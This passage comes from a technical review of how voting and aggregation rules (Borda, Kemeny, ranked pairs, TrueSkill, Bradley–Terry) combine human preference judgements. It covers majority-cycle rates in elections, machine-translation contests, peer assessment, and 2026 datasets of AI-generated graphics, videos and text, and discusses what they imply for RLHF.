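Equal ratings can make cycles more frequent. In survey data from Iceland's 2003 election, many respondents gave several parties the same rating, and 11% of resamples contained a cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella added small random amounts to the ratings to break these ties, the rate fell to 2%.

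Boehmer and Schaar handled incomplete rankings by deleting candidates and votes until every remaining vote ranked every remaining candidate. This avoids guessing at missing preferences, but it changes which candidates are compared. Their daily Spotify elections shrank from an average of 248 songs to 21. Every remaining song had appeared in the charts of every remaining country, so the elections lost local hits, on which countries probably differ most. Drawing 15 candidates at random from a long list also mixes strong and weak candidates, which may make contests more lopsided, and so less likely to produce cycles, than contests among the leading 15.

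Approval ballots contain even less information. A voter marks every acceptable candidate without ranking them, so many different sets of rankings could fit the same ballots. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, used a statistical model to infer which sets were possible in three-candidate elections. Six of their seven datasets had a majority order without cycles. In the seventh, some of the possible sets of rankings produced a majority cycle and others did not, so it was impossible to tell from the ballots whether there was one.

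Researchers can study only elections with suitable data. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out several US presidential elections because the surveys asked for ratings of only two candidates. Parties and primaries also remove many possible candidates before the general election. Publication may bias the record the other way, toward paradoxes, since a single election is more likely to attract an article if it contains one. Barbaro and Kurella's count is less prone to this bias because they used every election with the necessary ratings in a standing international survey.

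## What crowd ratings and translation contests show

Some paid crowd work has a right answer, so it can show which voting rule did better. Election ballots can only show when rules disagree, because nobody can check whether an election chose the right candidate. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) used crowd work to test voting rules on groups of ten people, a size much closer to an annotator pool than to an electorate. Contests between machine translation systems have no right answer, but they resemble RLHF more closely because people compare the outputs of competing programs.

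### Testing rules against a right answer

Mao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.10 to put four items in order. In one task, workers sorted pictures from fewest dots to most, with at least 200 dots in each. In the other, they sorted sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers knew the right order and controlled the difficulty. Neighbouring pictures differed by nine dots in the easiest sets and by three in the hardest.

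For each task, they made 40 sets of items at each of four difficulty levels and collected about 20 rankings per set. They then repeatedly drew ten of those rankings at random and applied five rules: plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a rule that fits a Thurstone model. Maximin ranks options by their worst result in any pairwise contest. The Thurstone model resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

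Every rule made more mistakes as the tasks got harder, and the best rule depended on the goal. When the goal was to pick the top item, Borda was consistently among the worst rules, while plurality was never the worst. When the goal was to recover the full order, plurality and maximin made clearly more mistakes than the other three rules, none of which was clearly best. The groups of ten overlap heavily because they come from the same 20 or so rankings, so the significance tests may overstate how certain these differences are.

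Mao and colleagues were surprised that Borda recovered the full order about as well as the much more complicated Thurstone model. This is less surprising given that Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda order when people compare every pair equally often.

### Why a right answer can favour one rule

If there is a true order, people who disagree with it are making mistakes, and the best rule is the one that allows for the mistakes they tend to make. Condorcet proposed a simple model of those mistakes. Each person orders every pair correctly with probability $p$, which is above one half, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. If a group's judgements disagree with a candidate order on $D$ comparisons in total, the probability of those judgements, supposing that order is the true one, is proportional to

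$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{D}$$

The fraction is below one, so the order with the fewest disagreements makes the judgements most likely. This is the Kemeny order, as H. P. Young showed in 1988.

Finding the best single option is a different problem, because several orders put the same option first and their probabilities must be added. Young showed that when $p$ is close to one half, the Borda winner is most likely to be the best option. Every order that puts A first disagrees with every vote against A. The other disagreements average out to the same number whichever option is first, so the option with the fewest votes against it is most likely to be best.

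In the earlier example, three annotators ranked the outputs A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Suppose the outputs have a true order and every order was equally likely beforehand. The best output is then more likely to be A, which Kemeny's rule picks, if $p$ is above about 59%, and B, which Borda's rule picks, if $p$ is lower. Under these assumptions, a researcher can decide between the two rules by measuring how often people are wrong.

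Real mistakes may not follow the model, however. When Mao and colleagues simulated groups of ten using Condorcet's model and Thurstone's, plurality was the worst rule for picking the top item and Borda was nearly always the best. Real workers came close to reversing that result. The researchers had expected some difference for the puzzles because effort varied widely. Most workers judged by eye, while a few wrote programs to find the exact number of moves. The researchers had no such explanation for the dots, but a few people sorting in the wrong direction could contribute. Under Borda, each of them cancels a correct worker's preference for the best item over the second-best, whereas under plurality they give neither item a vote.

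When annotators judge by taste, there is no error rate to measure. The two annotators who rank A last may want something different. If so, the choice between A and B is about how to treat them, not which output is truly best. A method that assumes a true order can treat such people badly. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) assumes that each annotator starts from the true preference and flips it with a probability that the method estimates for each person. If it estimates that an annotator flips 70% of the time, it counts her vote for A as evidence for B. That makes sense if she misread the instructions, but not if she has unusual taste.

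### Ranking translation systems by human judgement

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest between translation systems since 2006. Its organisers treated human judgement as the main measure of quality and used it to test automatic measures. Annotators ranked five translations of a sentence at a time from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into its ten pairs, then combined pairs from many sentences and annotators to rank the systems. OpenAI later also split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT.

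Until 2011, a system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, examined the 2010 contest for translation from English to Czech and found that the treatment of ties could reverse the order of two systems. One was CU-BOJAR, Bojar's own entry, and the other was PC-TRANS, a commercial product. The last row of the table follows from the other two:

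| Score | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and ties, out of all comparisons (official) | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Wins, out of all comparisons | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Wins, out of comparisons without a tie | 56.7% | 56.6% |

When ties are left out, the two systems score almost exactly the same. CU-BOJAR tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in about 13%, so rewarding ties puts CU-BOJAR ahead and penalising them puts PC-TRANS ahead. Bojar and colleagues suggest that PC-TRANS tied less because its output was less similar to other systems' output, and they recommend leaving ties out.

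Counting first places, a rule close to plurality, changes the order again and would have chosen a different winner. ONLINEB had the highest official score of any individual system in the contest, but it was the sole best of the five translations only 54 times, compared with 73 for CU-TECTO, another entry from Charles University in Prague, and 71 for PC-TRANS.

A system's official score also depended on which translations it was compared with. To check the annotators' work, the comparisons included a human translation of each sentence, called the reference. Annotators ranked it equal to or above the systems' translations about 96% of the time. A system compared with the reference more often would therefore be expected to lose more often, but the data only partly support this. In English-to-German, systems compared with the reference more often had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43,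 but in Spanish-to-English the correlation was +0.34.

Even with the reference left out, a system's score still depends on which opponents it happens to be compared with. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives an example with four systems and no disagreement, in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats D. Suppose B is compared with A three times and with C and D once each, so it wins two of five comparisons. C is compared with A and B once each and with D twice, so it wins two of four. The official formula then ranks C above B, although B won their only comparison.

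Better formulas cannot distinguish systems that people find equally good. Bojar and colleagues had six people compare CU-BOJAR with CU-TECTO on 63 sentences. Three people preferred CU-BOJAR more often, and three preferred CU-TECTO. Together they chose CU-BOJAR in 125 judgements and CU-TECTO in 118, and in the other 135 they called both translations fine or both wrong. All six agreed on only 24% of the sentences. Each system's main author took part without knowing which translations were his, and each slightly preferred his own.

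### Cycles among translation systems

The pairwise results from that contest contain a cycle. ONLINEB beat CU-TECTO by 56% to 29%, CU-TECTO beat UEDIN (the University of Edinburgh's system) by 44% to 36%, and UEDIN beat ONLINEB by 39% to 32%, with ties making up the rest. But judges compared each pair of systems only about 90 times on average, so the two narrower wins were by about six or seven judgements, and either could easily have been due to chance.

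Lopez found at least one cycle in 16 of 25 ranking tasks from the 2010 and 2011 contests. Eight of the nine tasks without a cycle were contests between a few systems that combine other systems' translations, and two of those eight had only two entrants, so a cycle was impossible. The other 17 tasks had between eight and 25 systems each, and all but one contained a cycle. Lopez considers this a strong inconsistency in the data. The rate is far higher than in elections, but a single cycle can easily arise when 25 systems make 2,300 groups of three and different people judge different sentences for each pair.

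To rank the systems despite the cycles, Lopez looked for the order that minimized the total lead of the majorities it contradicted. This is the Kemeny rule applied to the recorded comparisons. Finding this order is very slow in the worst case, but these tasks had few enough cycles that a simple program solved all 25 within minutes.

Across the 25 tasks, Lopez's rankings reversed majorities with combined leads of 396 judgements. The total was 1,140 for the official score, 979 for Bojar's formula and 1,215 for the share of outright wins. Lopez's method minimises this total, so it was bound to have the lowest, and the comparison does not show that its rankings are closer to the truth. But 396 is small relative to the roughly 187,000 comparisons in the tasks, including ties and comparisons with the reference, so the cycles involved mostly narrow leads.

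The 2010 French-to-English task, with 24 systems, was the hardest to rank. Even the best ranking contradicted 24 of the 276 majority results, and Lopez concluded that no sensible total order existed. But none of those 24 majorities led by more than six judgements, and 11 led by just one. With only about 28 comparisons per pair, the data fit a true order with sampling error about as well as they fit real cycles.

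Kendall's tau between the official ranking of these systems and Lopez's is about 0.86. The same four systems came last in both, but the University of Cambridge's system was fourth in one and ninth in the other. ONLINEB was first in Lopez's ranking and fourth in the official one.

The choice of rule also mattered when there were no cycles. In the 2011 English-to-Czech contest, CU-MARECEK was the Condorcet winner but ranked third on the official score, behind ONLINE-B and CU-BOJAR. The organisers still named it among the winners.

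The rankings changed most in a 2011 contest between eight Urdu-to-English systems. NUS-TESLA-F was second by share of outright wins and seventh in Lopez's ranking. The official score and the share of outright wins differ only in how they treat ties and the reference translation, yet they produced almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.19. The systems were very close, however. Lopez's order and the order by outright wins differ on ten pairs, and the winners of those pairs led by an average of about ten judgements in roughly 170 comparisons. Both orders have the same system in last place.

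Across these contests, the choice of aggregation rule mattered most for systems that annotators could barely tell apart. This is reassuring for someone who wants to avoid a bad system, but less so for someone choosing among the top systems, which are often nearly equal.

### What the contests adopted

The organisers accepted two of Bojar and colleagues' recommendations. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012), in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, removed ties and comparisons with the reference from the official score. They also let systems share first place when no other system was significantly better than any of them, as five of the 15 French-to-English systems did. For English-to-German, they published five rankings that year, each from a different method.

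*Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) proposed replacing win counts with TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed to rate players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill tracks an estimate of each system's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each comparison, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls. The change is larger when the result is surprising or the estimate is uncertain, so beating a strong rival counts for more than beating a weak one. TrueSkill treats a tie as evidence that two systems have similar skill, so there is no need to reward, penalise or discard ties.

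The contests had no right answer, so Sakaguchi and colleagues compared methods by how well they predicted annotators' judgements. They fitted each method to between 400 and 6,400 comparisons from the 2013 contest and tested it on 2,000 others. TrueSkill was the most accurate. Predictive accuracy is a useful test of whether scores describe the annotators, but it does not determine whose preferences should count. TrueSkill's estimates, like a reward model's scores, cannot represent a cycle.

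TrueSkill can also select which systems to compare next, giving priority to closely matched pairs. Annotators then need to make fewer judgements, because they spend less time confirming that a good system beats a bad one. This selection also changes how often each pair appears in the data, which can affect the final ranking of systems, as with Bradley–Terry scores.

WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014 to 2016, according to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation metrics*. Both before and after adopting TrueSkill, the organisers grouped systems that they could not reliably separate. They recalculated the ranking on 1,000 random resamples of the judgements, dropped each system's 25 best and 25 worst positions, and grouped systems whose remaining ranges overlapped. In the 2013 French-to-English contest, 13 systems fell into eight groups.

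From 2017, the main measures were averages of the scores people gave to individual translations, adjusted for how strict or lenient each person was. Averages always produce an order, so cycles can no longer appear in the results, though people's pairwise preferences might still contain them.

### Group size and ties in peer assessment

*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (Dery, 2022) varied the number of people whose judgements a rule combines. In ten class sessions, 244 university students each graded 8 to 12 project presentations on a five-point scale. When a student gave two projects the same grade, they chose the better one in an app, which gave every student a full ranking. The app inserted each new project into the student's existing ranking, so cycles could not appear within one student's judgements.

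Students graded generously, and most projects had a median grade of "Outstanding" or "Very Good", so ranking projects by median alone would have left many tied. Dery compared seven methods. Two ranked projects by median and then used either Borda or Copeland to break ties. Four broke ties using the grades above and below the median, and the last used the average grade.

Dery drew 50 random groups of each size from two to 20 students. Larger groups produced fewer ties under every method. The Borda version generally left the fewest, especially in small groups. The Copeland version sometimes did better when the number of students was odd, since an odd group cannot split equally over a pair. Both versions had an advantage partly because they used the students' answers about which of two equally graded projects was better, which the other five methods ignored.

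The methods rarely ordered a pair of projects differently. On average, the Borda and Copeland versions differed on 1.3% of pairs, and the largest difference between any two methods was 4.0%, or fewer than two of the 45 pairs among ten projects. The Borda and Copeland versions agree partly because both rank projects by median first. In the first session, the medians from all 27 students determined the order of 24 of the 45 pairs before either rule was applied. Dery reports only overall averages, so it is unclear whether the rules disagree more in groups of three than in groups of 20.

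## Majority cycles in datasets with several annotators per prompt

The most direct evidence about majority cycles in human feedback would come from datasets in which several annotators judge the same AI outputs. Researchers have published cycle rates, both in 2026, for two such datasets, one of graphic designs and one of videos. Nobody appears to have published a rate for text, which most human feedback is about.

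### What a dataset needs

Finding a majority cycle among the outputs for one prompt requires at least three outputs, at least three annotators and a judgement of every pair. The same people should judge all the pairs, because having different people judge each pair creates extra cycles. The published data must also keep each person's judgements separate.

Most preference datasets lack at least one of these. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which two groups of annotators had judged the same items, and found two well-known ones unusable. PRISM has enough outputs, because several AI models answer each participant's opening message, but only one person judges each conversation. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave which score. It gives each response a combined score for each of several qualities, and combining the scores hides any cycle.

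Jha could use MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. But each item is a single pair, which can't form a cycle. A researcher could combine the items to look for cycles among the six models, but as on Chatbot Arena, such a cycle might come from the mix of prompts. Four judges also tie often, and the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha's other source, a set of 3,355 human votes from the MT-Bench benchmark, also covers six models, but only 292 comparisons have votes from both the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited.

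Image datasets have similar gaps. HPSv2, a collection of judgements of AI-generated images, has only one annotator per pair in its training data, according to *TASTE*. ImageReward has rankings of four to nine images per prompt, but its public version doesn't identify the annotators. DesignPref links its 12,000 comparisons of user-interface designs to the 20 designers who judged them, but its creators had not released the data when *TASTE* appeared.

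*Hidden Consensus* (2026) examines 107 prompts with three annotators each and counts how many responses at least two of the three found acceptable. More than one response met this standard on 79.4% of the prompts, and none did on 0.9%. Even with three annotators per prompt, these counts cannot reveal a majority cycle, because they don't show which of two acceptable responses an annotator prefers. They do suggest that some cycles would be fairly harmless, since a developer loses less by choosing arbitrarily among responses that most annotators accept.

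### Designers' judgements of AI graphics

*TASTE* has the right structure for detecting majority cycles. It recruited ten professional graphic designers through Contra, a network for creative workers, paid them about $90 an hour, and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group judged images against an aesthetic brief and the other against a literal description of the layout. The prompts asked for commercial work such as posters, flyers and logos, and four image generators each produced one design per prompt.

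Designers saw two unlabelled images at a time and clicked on the one they preferred, with no option to call a tie. The researchers converted each designer's choices into a ranking of the four images. They then worked out the majority preference on each pair and recorded whether any three images formed a cycle. They did this for nine criteria, using a separate set of 80 prompts for each:

| Group | Criterion | Average Kendall's tau between designers | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) | Cycle rate |
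|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Overall preference | 0.16 | 12 | 15% |
| Aesthetics | Mood and tone | 0.15 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Aesthetics | Visual hierarchy | 0.13 | 7 | 9% |
| Aesthetics | Colour harmony | 0.10 | 11 | 14% |
| Aesthetics | Typography | 0.12 | 6 | 7.5% |
| Descriptions | Overall preference | 0.16 | 12 | 15% |
| Descriptions | Colour accuracy | 0.14 | 9 | 11% |
| Descriptions | Spatial accuracy | 0.18 | 12 | 15% |
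| Descriptions | Typography | 0.22 | 5 | 6% |

The random-ranking baseline for five annotators and four outputs is 21.1%, or about 17 prompts in 80. Every criterion had fewer cycles than that, and the difference was statistically significant for four: visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and both kinds of typography. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, and the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by nine. Only the two typography criteria meet this stricter threshold, and visual hierarchy narrowly misses it.

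The combined result is much clearer than the separate tests. Across all nine criteria, 84 of 720 prompts (11.7%) had a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 152, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The differences between criteria are no larger than chance would produce if every criterion had the same true rate, so there is little reason to think that designers form cycles more often over colour harmony than over typography.

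Cycles are still far more common here than in national elections, partly because the studies count them differently. Barbaro and Kurella counted cyclic groups of three, whereas *TASTE* counts a prompt as cyclic if any of its four groups of three forms a cycle. If rankings were random, about a third of cyclic prompts would still have a Condorcet winner. *TASTE* does not report what share of its prompts lacked a Condorcet winner, but that share cannot exceed the cycle rate.

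Weak agreement explains much of the rest. The five designers split 3 to 2 on 47% of pairs and 4 to 1 on 36%, and all agreed on only 17%. On almost half of the pairs, one designer switching sides would have reversed the majority. Random rankings would give 3 to 2 splits on 62.5% of pairs, so the designers shared some preferences, but not many.

### Comparison with sushi, films and photographic images

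To put these rates in context, *TASTE* drew groups of five people and four items from three older datasets. In the Sushi dataset, about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. MovieLens contains film ratings from tens of thousands of people on a five-point scale. The HPSv2 test data has ten annotators per prompt and images from nine generators, of which *TASTE* used the four that people ranked highest. The designers' row in the table combines all nine criteria:

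| Data | Average Kendall's tau | Groups with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0 | 21.1% |
| MovieLens | 0.22 | 14.6% |
| *TASTE* designers | 0.15 | 11.7% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 10.7% |
| HPSv2 test images | 0.30 | 6.0% |

Designers judging graphics agreed with each other about as much as diners ranking sushi did, and the two groups had about the same cycle rate. The HPSv2 annotators agreed most and had the fewest cycles. MovieLens doesn't fit this pattern, since it had more agreement than Sushi but also more cycles. This may be because people often give several films the same rating. *TASTE* needed a strict ranking of the four films, so it had to break these ties, and breaking ties arbitrarily can create cycles.

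The Sushi result helps show whether findings from large electorates apply to small groups. Its 10.7% figure is for groups of five drawn from thousands of people, and a cycle in such a group does not mean that the whole population has one. The same is true of the designers. If their cycles come from a weak shared preference order obscured by individual differences, a larger group would have fewer cycles.

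### Whether the designers could have shown individual cycles

*TASTE* reports that no single designer's judgements on a prompt formed a cycle. Five designers judged each of the 720 prompts, making 3,600 sets of choices. Each set compares four images, and three of the six pairs are not adjacent in the designer's ranking. Mistakenly choosing the lower-ranked image in any one of these three pairs creates a cycle. The absence of cycles is surprising, because an error rate of just 1% on these pairs would have produced cycles in about 108 sets.

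People are rarely that consistent, as Butler and Pogrebna's students showed when they judged the same lotteries twice. The designers in the aesthetics group had about a week for 400 prompts, or 2,400 comparisons each if they judged every pair. They may have been more careful than the students, and many of their choices were probably easier. Even so, the absence of cycles suggests that something in the collection process removed or prevented them.

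*TASTE* states that each designer made all six comparisons for a prompt, which would allow cycles, but it also states that designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled". If the software stopped showing pairs once the choices implied a complete ranking, it would have inferred the remaining choices, and no cycle could have appeared. A later step could also have removed cycles, because the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's choices and sorted the images by score. If they looked for cycles only in those rankings, they could not have found any.

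The majority-cycle rates do not depend on the answer, because the researchers calculated the observed rates from consistent individual rankings, and the random-ranking baseline assumes such rankings too. But *TASTE* is weak evidence that professional annotators have no individual cycles. Stronger evidence would require the designers' original clicks, in order, and preferably some repeated pairs.

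### Whether low cycle rates rule out factions

*TASTE* infers from its low cycle rates that the designers shared a weak common order and did not divide into factions, although two factions would also produce no cycles. Based on this inference, it recommends training one model on everyone's judgements, since a method that looks for separate groups would find none.

Real designers would follow a camp's ranking only loosely, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Suppose all five designers share one order for each prompt, and each follows it 39% of the time and otherwise ranks at random. Their average Kendall's tau is then 0.15, as in the data, and 13% of prompts have a cycle. Now suppose three designers share one order and the other two share an unrelated one, and each follows their own camp's order 62% of the time and otherwise ranks at random. The average tau is again 0.15,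 and 14% of prompts have a cycle.

A single shared order predicts about 95 prompts with a cycle out of 720, and two camps predict about 99. The actual number was 84. Chance would typically shift the count by about nine in either direction, so this count cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart. The cycle rates are, however, evidence against three evenly matched camps with rotated rankings, which would have produced many more cycles.

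*TASTE* also checked which designers agree with each other, which is a better way to look for camps. In the aesthetics group, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. In the descriptions group, one designer was in that pair on three of the four criteria. This looks more like one dissenter in each group than an even split. *TASTE* treats these designers as outliers and suggests giving their judgements less weight or collecting a second round, without excluding them.

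But the one dissenter in a group of five may belong to a sizeable minority, perhaps a fifth of all designers, or may just have unusual taste. The group is too small to show which. If such a minority exists, the majority will outvote it on prompt after prompt, and the cycle rate will stay low.

### Rankings of AI videos

The other published rate comes from *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that chooses a video generator for each user. Nine annotators took part, five of them professional video creators. The researchers used 277 prompts, some of them twice, once as text alone and once with a reference image, which gave 394 requests. They call the set of videos made for one request a pool. The pools contain 3,128 videos from 30 generators, about eight per pool.

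Annotators first checked each video for faults such as garbled text or unnatural movement. They then ranked up to six videos at a time, with ties allowed. Larger pools needed several groups, linked by two videos that appeared in every group. For each pair, Tam and colleagues took the most common answer among win, loss and tie, and dropped the pair if no answer was most common.

They found a majority cycle in 7% of pools, or about 28 of 394. They do not give a chance baseline, and several features of the data make the rate hard to interpret:

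- Pools differ in size, and larger pools have more groups of three that could form a cycle.
- Annotators did not compare every pair. Pools of this size contain at least 10,800 pairs in total, but the dataset has results for only 8,181, and the researchers dropped 1,119 of those as unclear. A cycle that depends on a missing pair cannot appear.
- The researchers gave priority to comparisons between generators of similar rank. Close contests produce more cycles.
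- Different annotators may have judged different pairs in the same pool, which also produces more cycles.

These effects work in opposite directions, so 7% could be above or below the rate for random rankings, and it doesn't show that video annotators form fewer cycles than *TASTE*'s designers. Tam and colleagues have published the data, so another researcher could calculate a baseline by shuffling each annotator's rankings within each group and counting the cycles again. This would preserve the missing pairs, the ties and the differences in pool size.

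Only 58% of pools had a unique "consensus winner", which Tam and colleagues define as the video with the highest win rate, counting a tie as half a win and giving more weight to pairs that more annotators judged. This differs from a Condorcet winner. In the other 42% of pools, at least two videos tied for first. Cycles can account for at most 7 of those 42 percentage points, so most of the ties must have other causes, and the small number of annotators is a likely one. For someone who needs a single winner from a few annotators, ties are a more common problem than cycles.

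Tam and colleagues describe one cyclic pool in detail. Three annotators found every video acceptable, and each had a different favourite: Grok Imagine, FLUX 3 and LTX 2.5 Fast. Majorities preferred Grok Imagine to FLUX 3, FLUX 3 to LTX 2.5 Fast, and LTX 2.5 Fast to Grok Imagine, and the three videos tied on win rate. They point out that no aggregation rule could choose a winner that more than one annotator endorses. If endorsing a video means ranking it first, that is true whenever three people have three different favourites, with or without a cycle. In another example, all three annotators ranked the consensus winner second.

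Their data also suggest that cycles are most likely among good videos. When an annotator had rejected at least one of two videos, two annotators chose the same video 83–85% of the time. When both videos were acceptable and free of marked faults, agreement fell to 57% for videos made from text and 62% for videos made from an image. Videos with obvious failures lose by wide margins, which prevent cycles. As generators improve, more comparisons will be between good videos, and cycles may become more common. Tam and colleagues did not report cycle rates separately for good and bad videos, so this remains a prediction.

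### The missing evidence on text

Some research on cycles in text preferences uses cycles that the researchers constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, selected sets of responses whose ratings on different criteria could form a cycle, so its data cannot show how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues, who proved that cycles become almost certain among very many outputs, cite only the Danish poll on prime ministers as evidence of cycles in real data. No majority-cycle rate appears to exist for the public preference datasets OpenAssistant, MultiPref or Community Alignment.

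*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversations in 35 languages, written and judged by more than 13,500 volunteers. People wrote most of the assistant's replies, so the judgements mainly concern human writing. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to each message, and the organisers combined their rankings using a version of ranked pairs.

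Ranked pairs skips any majority result that would complete a cycle. The organisers could have recorded how often this happened, but their paper gives no figure. Readers can't work it out from the dataset's merged ranks either, which look the same whether or not the software skipped a result.

The instructions to volunteers may also have reduced cycles. Volunteers were asked to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not to rank replies by length or personal belief. Shared instructions like these encourage people to rank replies in a similar order, so the cycle rate in OpenAssistant might be lower than among people who simply choose the answer they like best.

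CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, is a better candidate. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, showed each of them up to 20 prompts about contested values, and asked them to rank four answers to each prompt. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained. The participants also rated possible criteria for a good answer, and about 17 people on average rated each criterion. According to OpenAI, three of the four answers were designed to express different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

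Hitzig and colleagues focus on the criteria and do not report a cycle rate. In a follow-up study, they produce a single group order by averaging each answer's position across participants, a form of Borda count that does not reveal majority cycles. But the published data include each participant's ranking with an anonymous identifier, so anyone can count the majorities.

One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A sets out the considerations on each side, B stresses personal freedom, C defends beef as part of many cultures, and D argues that eating it is wrong. Fourteen people ranked the four answers. A beat B by 7 to 6, with one tie. A and B each beat C by 12 to 2, and C beat D by 10 to 0, with four ties. The majority order is A, B, C, D. B could easily have beaten A, but that would not have created a cycle, because both beat C and D comfortably.

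A single prompt cannot show how common majority cycles are across the dataset, and participants may divide differently over questions where neutral answers are less popular. Counting the cycles in the remaining prompts would be straightforward. The main difficulty is the baseline, which would have to match the number of people who ranked each prompt and how often they gave tied ranks.

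## Comparing aggregation rules on the same judgements of AI outputs

Most developers fit a reward model directly to annotators' comparisons, which usually amounts to using Borda's rule without choosing it. Kilcher and colleagues on the OpenAssistant team deliberately chose ranked pairs to merge their volunteers' rankings, because they thought people's preferences varied too much to rely on any one person's ranking. They prepared the merged rankings for training reward models.

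### Merging rankings before training

Ranked pairs accepts majority results from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. OpenAssistant's software then builds the merged ranking from the top down. At each step, it picks a reply that no other remaining reply beats in the accepted results.

The eleven annotators' rankings from earlier show how ranked pairs handles a cycle. Five annotators ranked the outputs A, B, C, four ranked them B, C, A and two ranked them C, A, B. B beats C by 9 to 2, A beats B by 7 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Ranked pairs accepts the two larger majorities and skips the smallest, which gives A, B, C. This merged ranking places A above C, although six of the eleven annotators prefer C. It also omits the sizes of the majorities, so a reward model trained on it learns the preference for A over C as strongly as the preference for B over C.

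Skipping the weakest majority is a sensible way to break a cycle, but it doesn't work with only three annotators. When three annotators with consistent rankings produce a cycle among three outputs, every majority is 2 to 1. None is weakest, so the result depends on the order in which the software happens to process them.

Many OpenAssistant messages may have had too few replies for the choice of aggregation rule to matter. Kilcher and colleagues list settings that allow at most two replies to a message, though the settings changed during the project. With two replies, a cycle is impossible and every rule in this comparison reduces to a majority vote.

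Where there are more replies, merging the rankings first can change what the reward model learns. In the earlier five-annotator example, a reward model fitted to all the comparisons ranks B first, but one fitted to the merged ranking ranks A first. The team also trained one version of the Falcon language model only on top-ranked conversations, so the aggregation rule helped determine which replies that model learned to imitate.

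### Six rules that gave the same order

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied several aggregation rules to the same judgements of outputs from five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They trained four of the versions on judgements from PRISM, selecting or weighting the participants differently for each, and left the fifth without this training. They mainly wanted to know whether a more representative group of annotators produces a better model, and they used several rules to check that the result did not depend on the scoring method.

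The votes in this comparison came from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rather than from people. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped draw up, then ranked the five versions' answers to each question from best to worst. It ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers presented in a different order each time, producing 15,000 rankings.

All six rules gave the order in the table. A version's Borda score is the average number of its four rivals that it beat per ranking.

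| Judgements used in training | Borda score | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score | Plackett–Luce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 people drawn by lottery to match US demographics | 2.46 | 61.5% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PRISM's own US sample of 230 people | 2.12 | 53.0% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| All 1,394 people, weighted by their chance in the lottery | 2.01 | 50.1% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| All 1,394 people, unweighted | 1.93 | 48.2% | −0.07 | 0.03 |
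| None | 1.49 | 37.2% | −0.43 | −0.58 |

Plackett–Luce scores come from fitting the Luce model to whole rankings. The other three rules were Copeland, Kemeny and the Mallows model.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of these rules are nearly the same. Sana and colleagues calculated "Copeland" scores by subtracting each version's losses from its wins over all 15,000 rankings. This counts individual wins instead of majority contests, so it is the Borda score on a different scale. The Mallows model is the same as Condorcet's model of mistakes, and its best-fitting order is always the Kemeny order. Bradley–Terry scores also rank versions by total wins when every pair appears equally often, although here Sana and colleagues appear to have fitted them to one majority result per pair on each question. The six rules therefore provide about three different tests: total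 wins, Plackett–Luce and Kemeny.

The five versions were also fairly close. The version trained on everyone with weights beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of rankings (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). In the largest gap Sana and colleagues report between two trained versions, the lottery panel's version beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

Individual rankings followed the overall order only loosely. The fitted Mallows model implies that a typical ranking agreed with that order on about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. But when GPT-5.2 ranked the same answers again, it gave the same result on about 89% of pairs. Most of the variation therefore came from the questions, with different versions doing better on different ones. The "voters" in this comparison were 3,000 questions, all judged by GPT-5.2.

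With thousands of questions, even a weak tendency is enough for different rules to produce the same order. A small sample would be much less reliable. If a researcher took one ranking from each of five random questions, most of the five rankings would place the weighted version above the unweighted one only about 54% of the time, and the lottery panel's version above the unweighted one about 71% of the time.

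Sana and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller Llama models (one and three billion parameters) and again found the same order under every rule they report. The gaps were narrowest for the smallest model, and its Kemeny order was the same in 94% of resamples. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because they resampled individual rankings and treated the five repeated rankings of a question as independent. The study is good evidence that these rules agree when there are many rankings and no strong factions. It doesn't test the case that worries Borda's critics, where people's preferences conflict.

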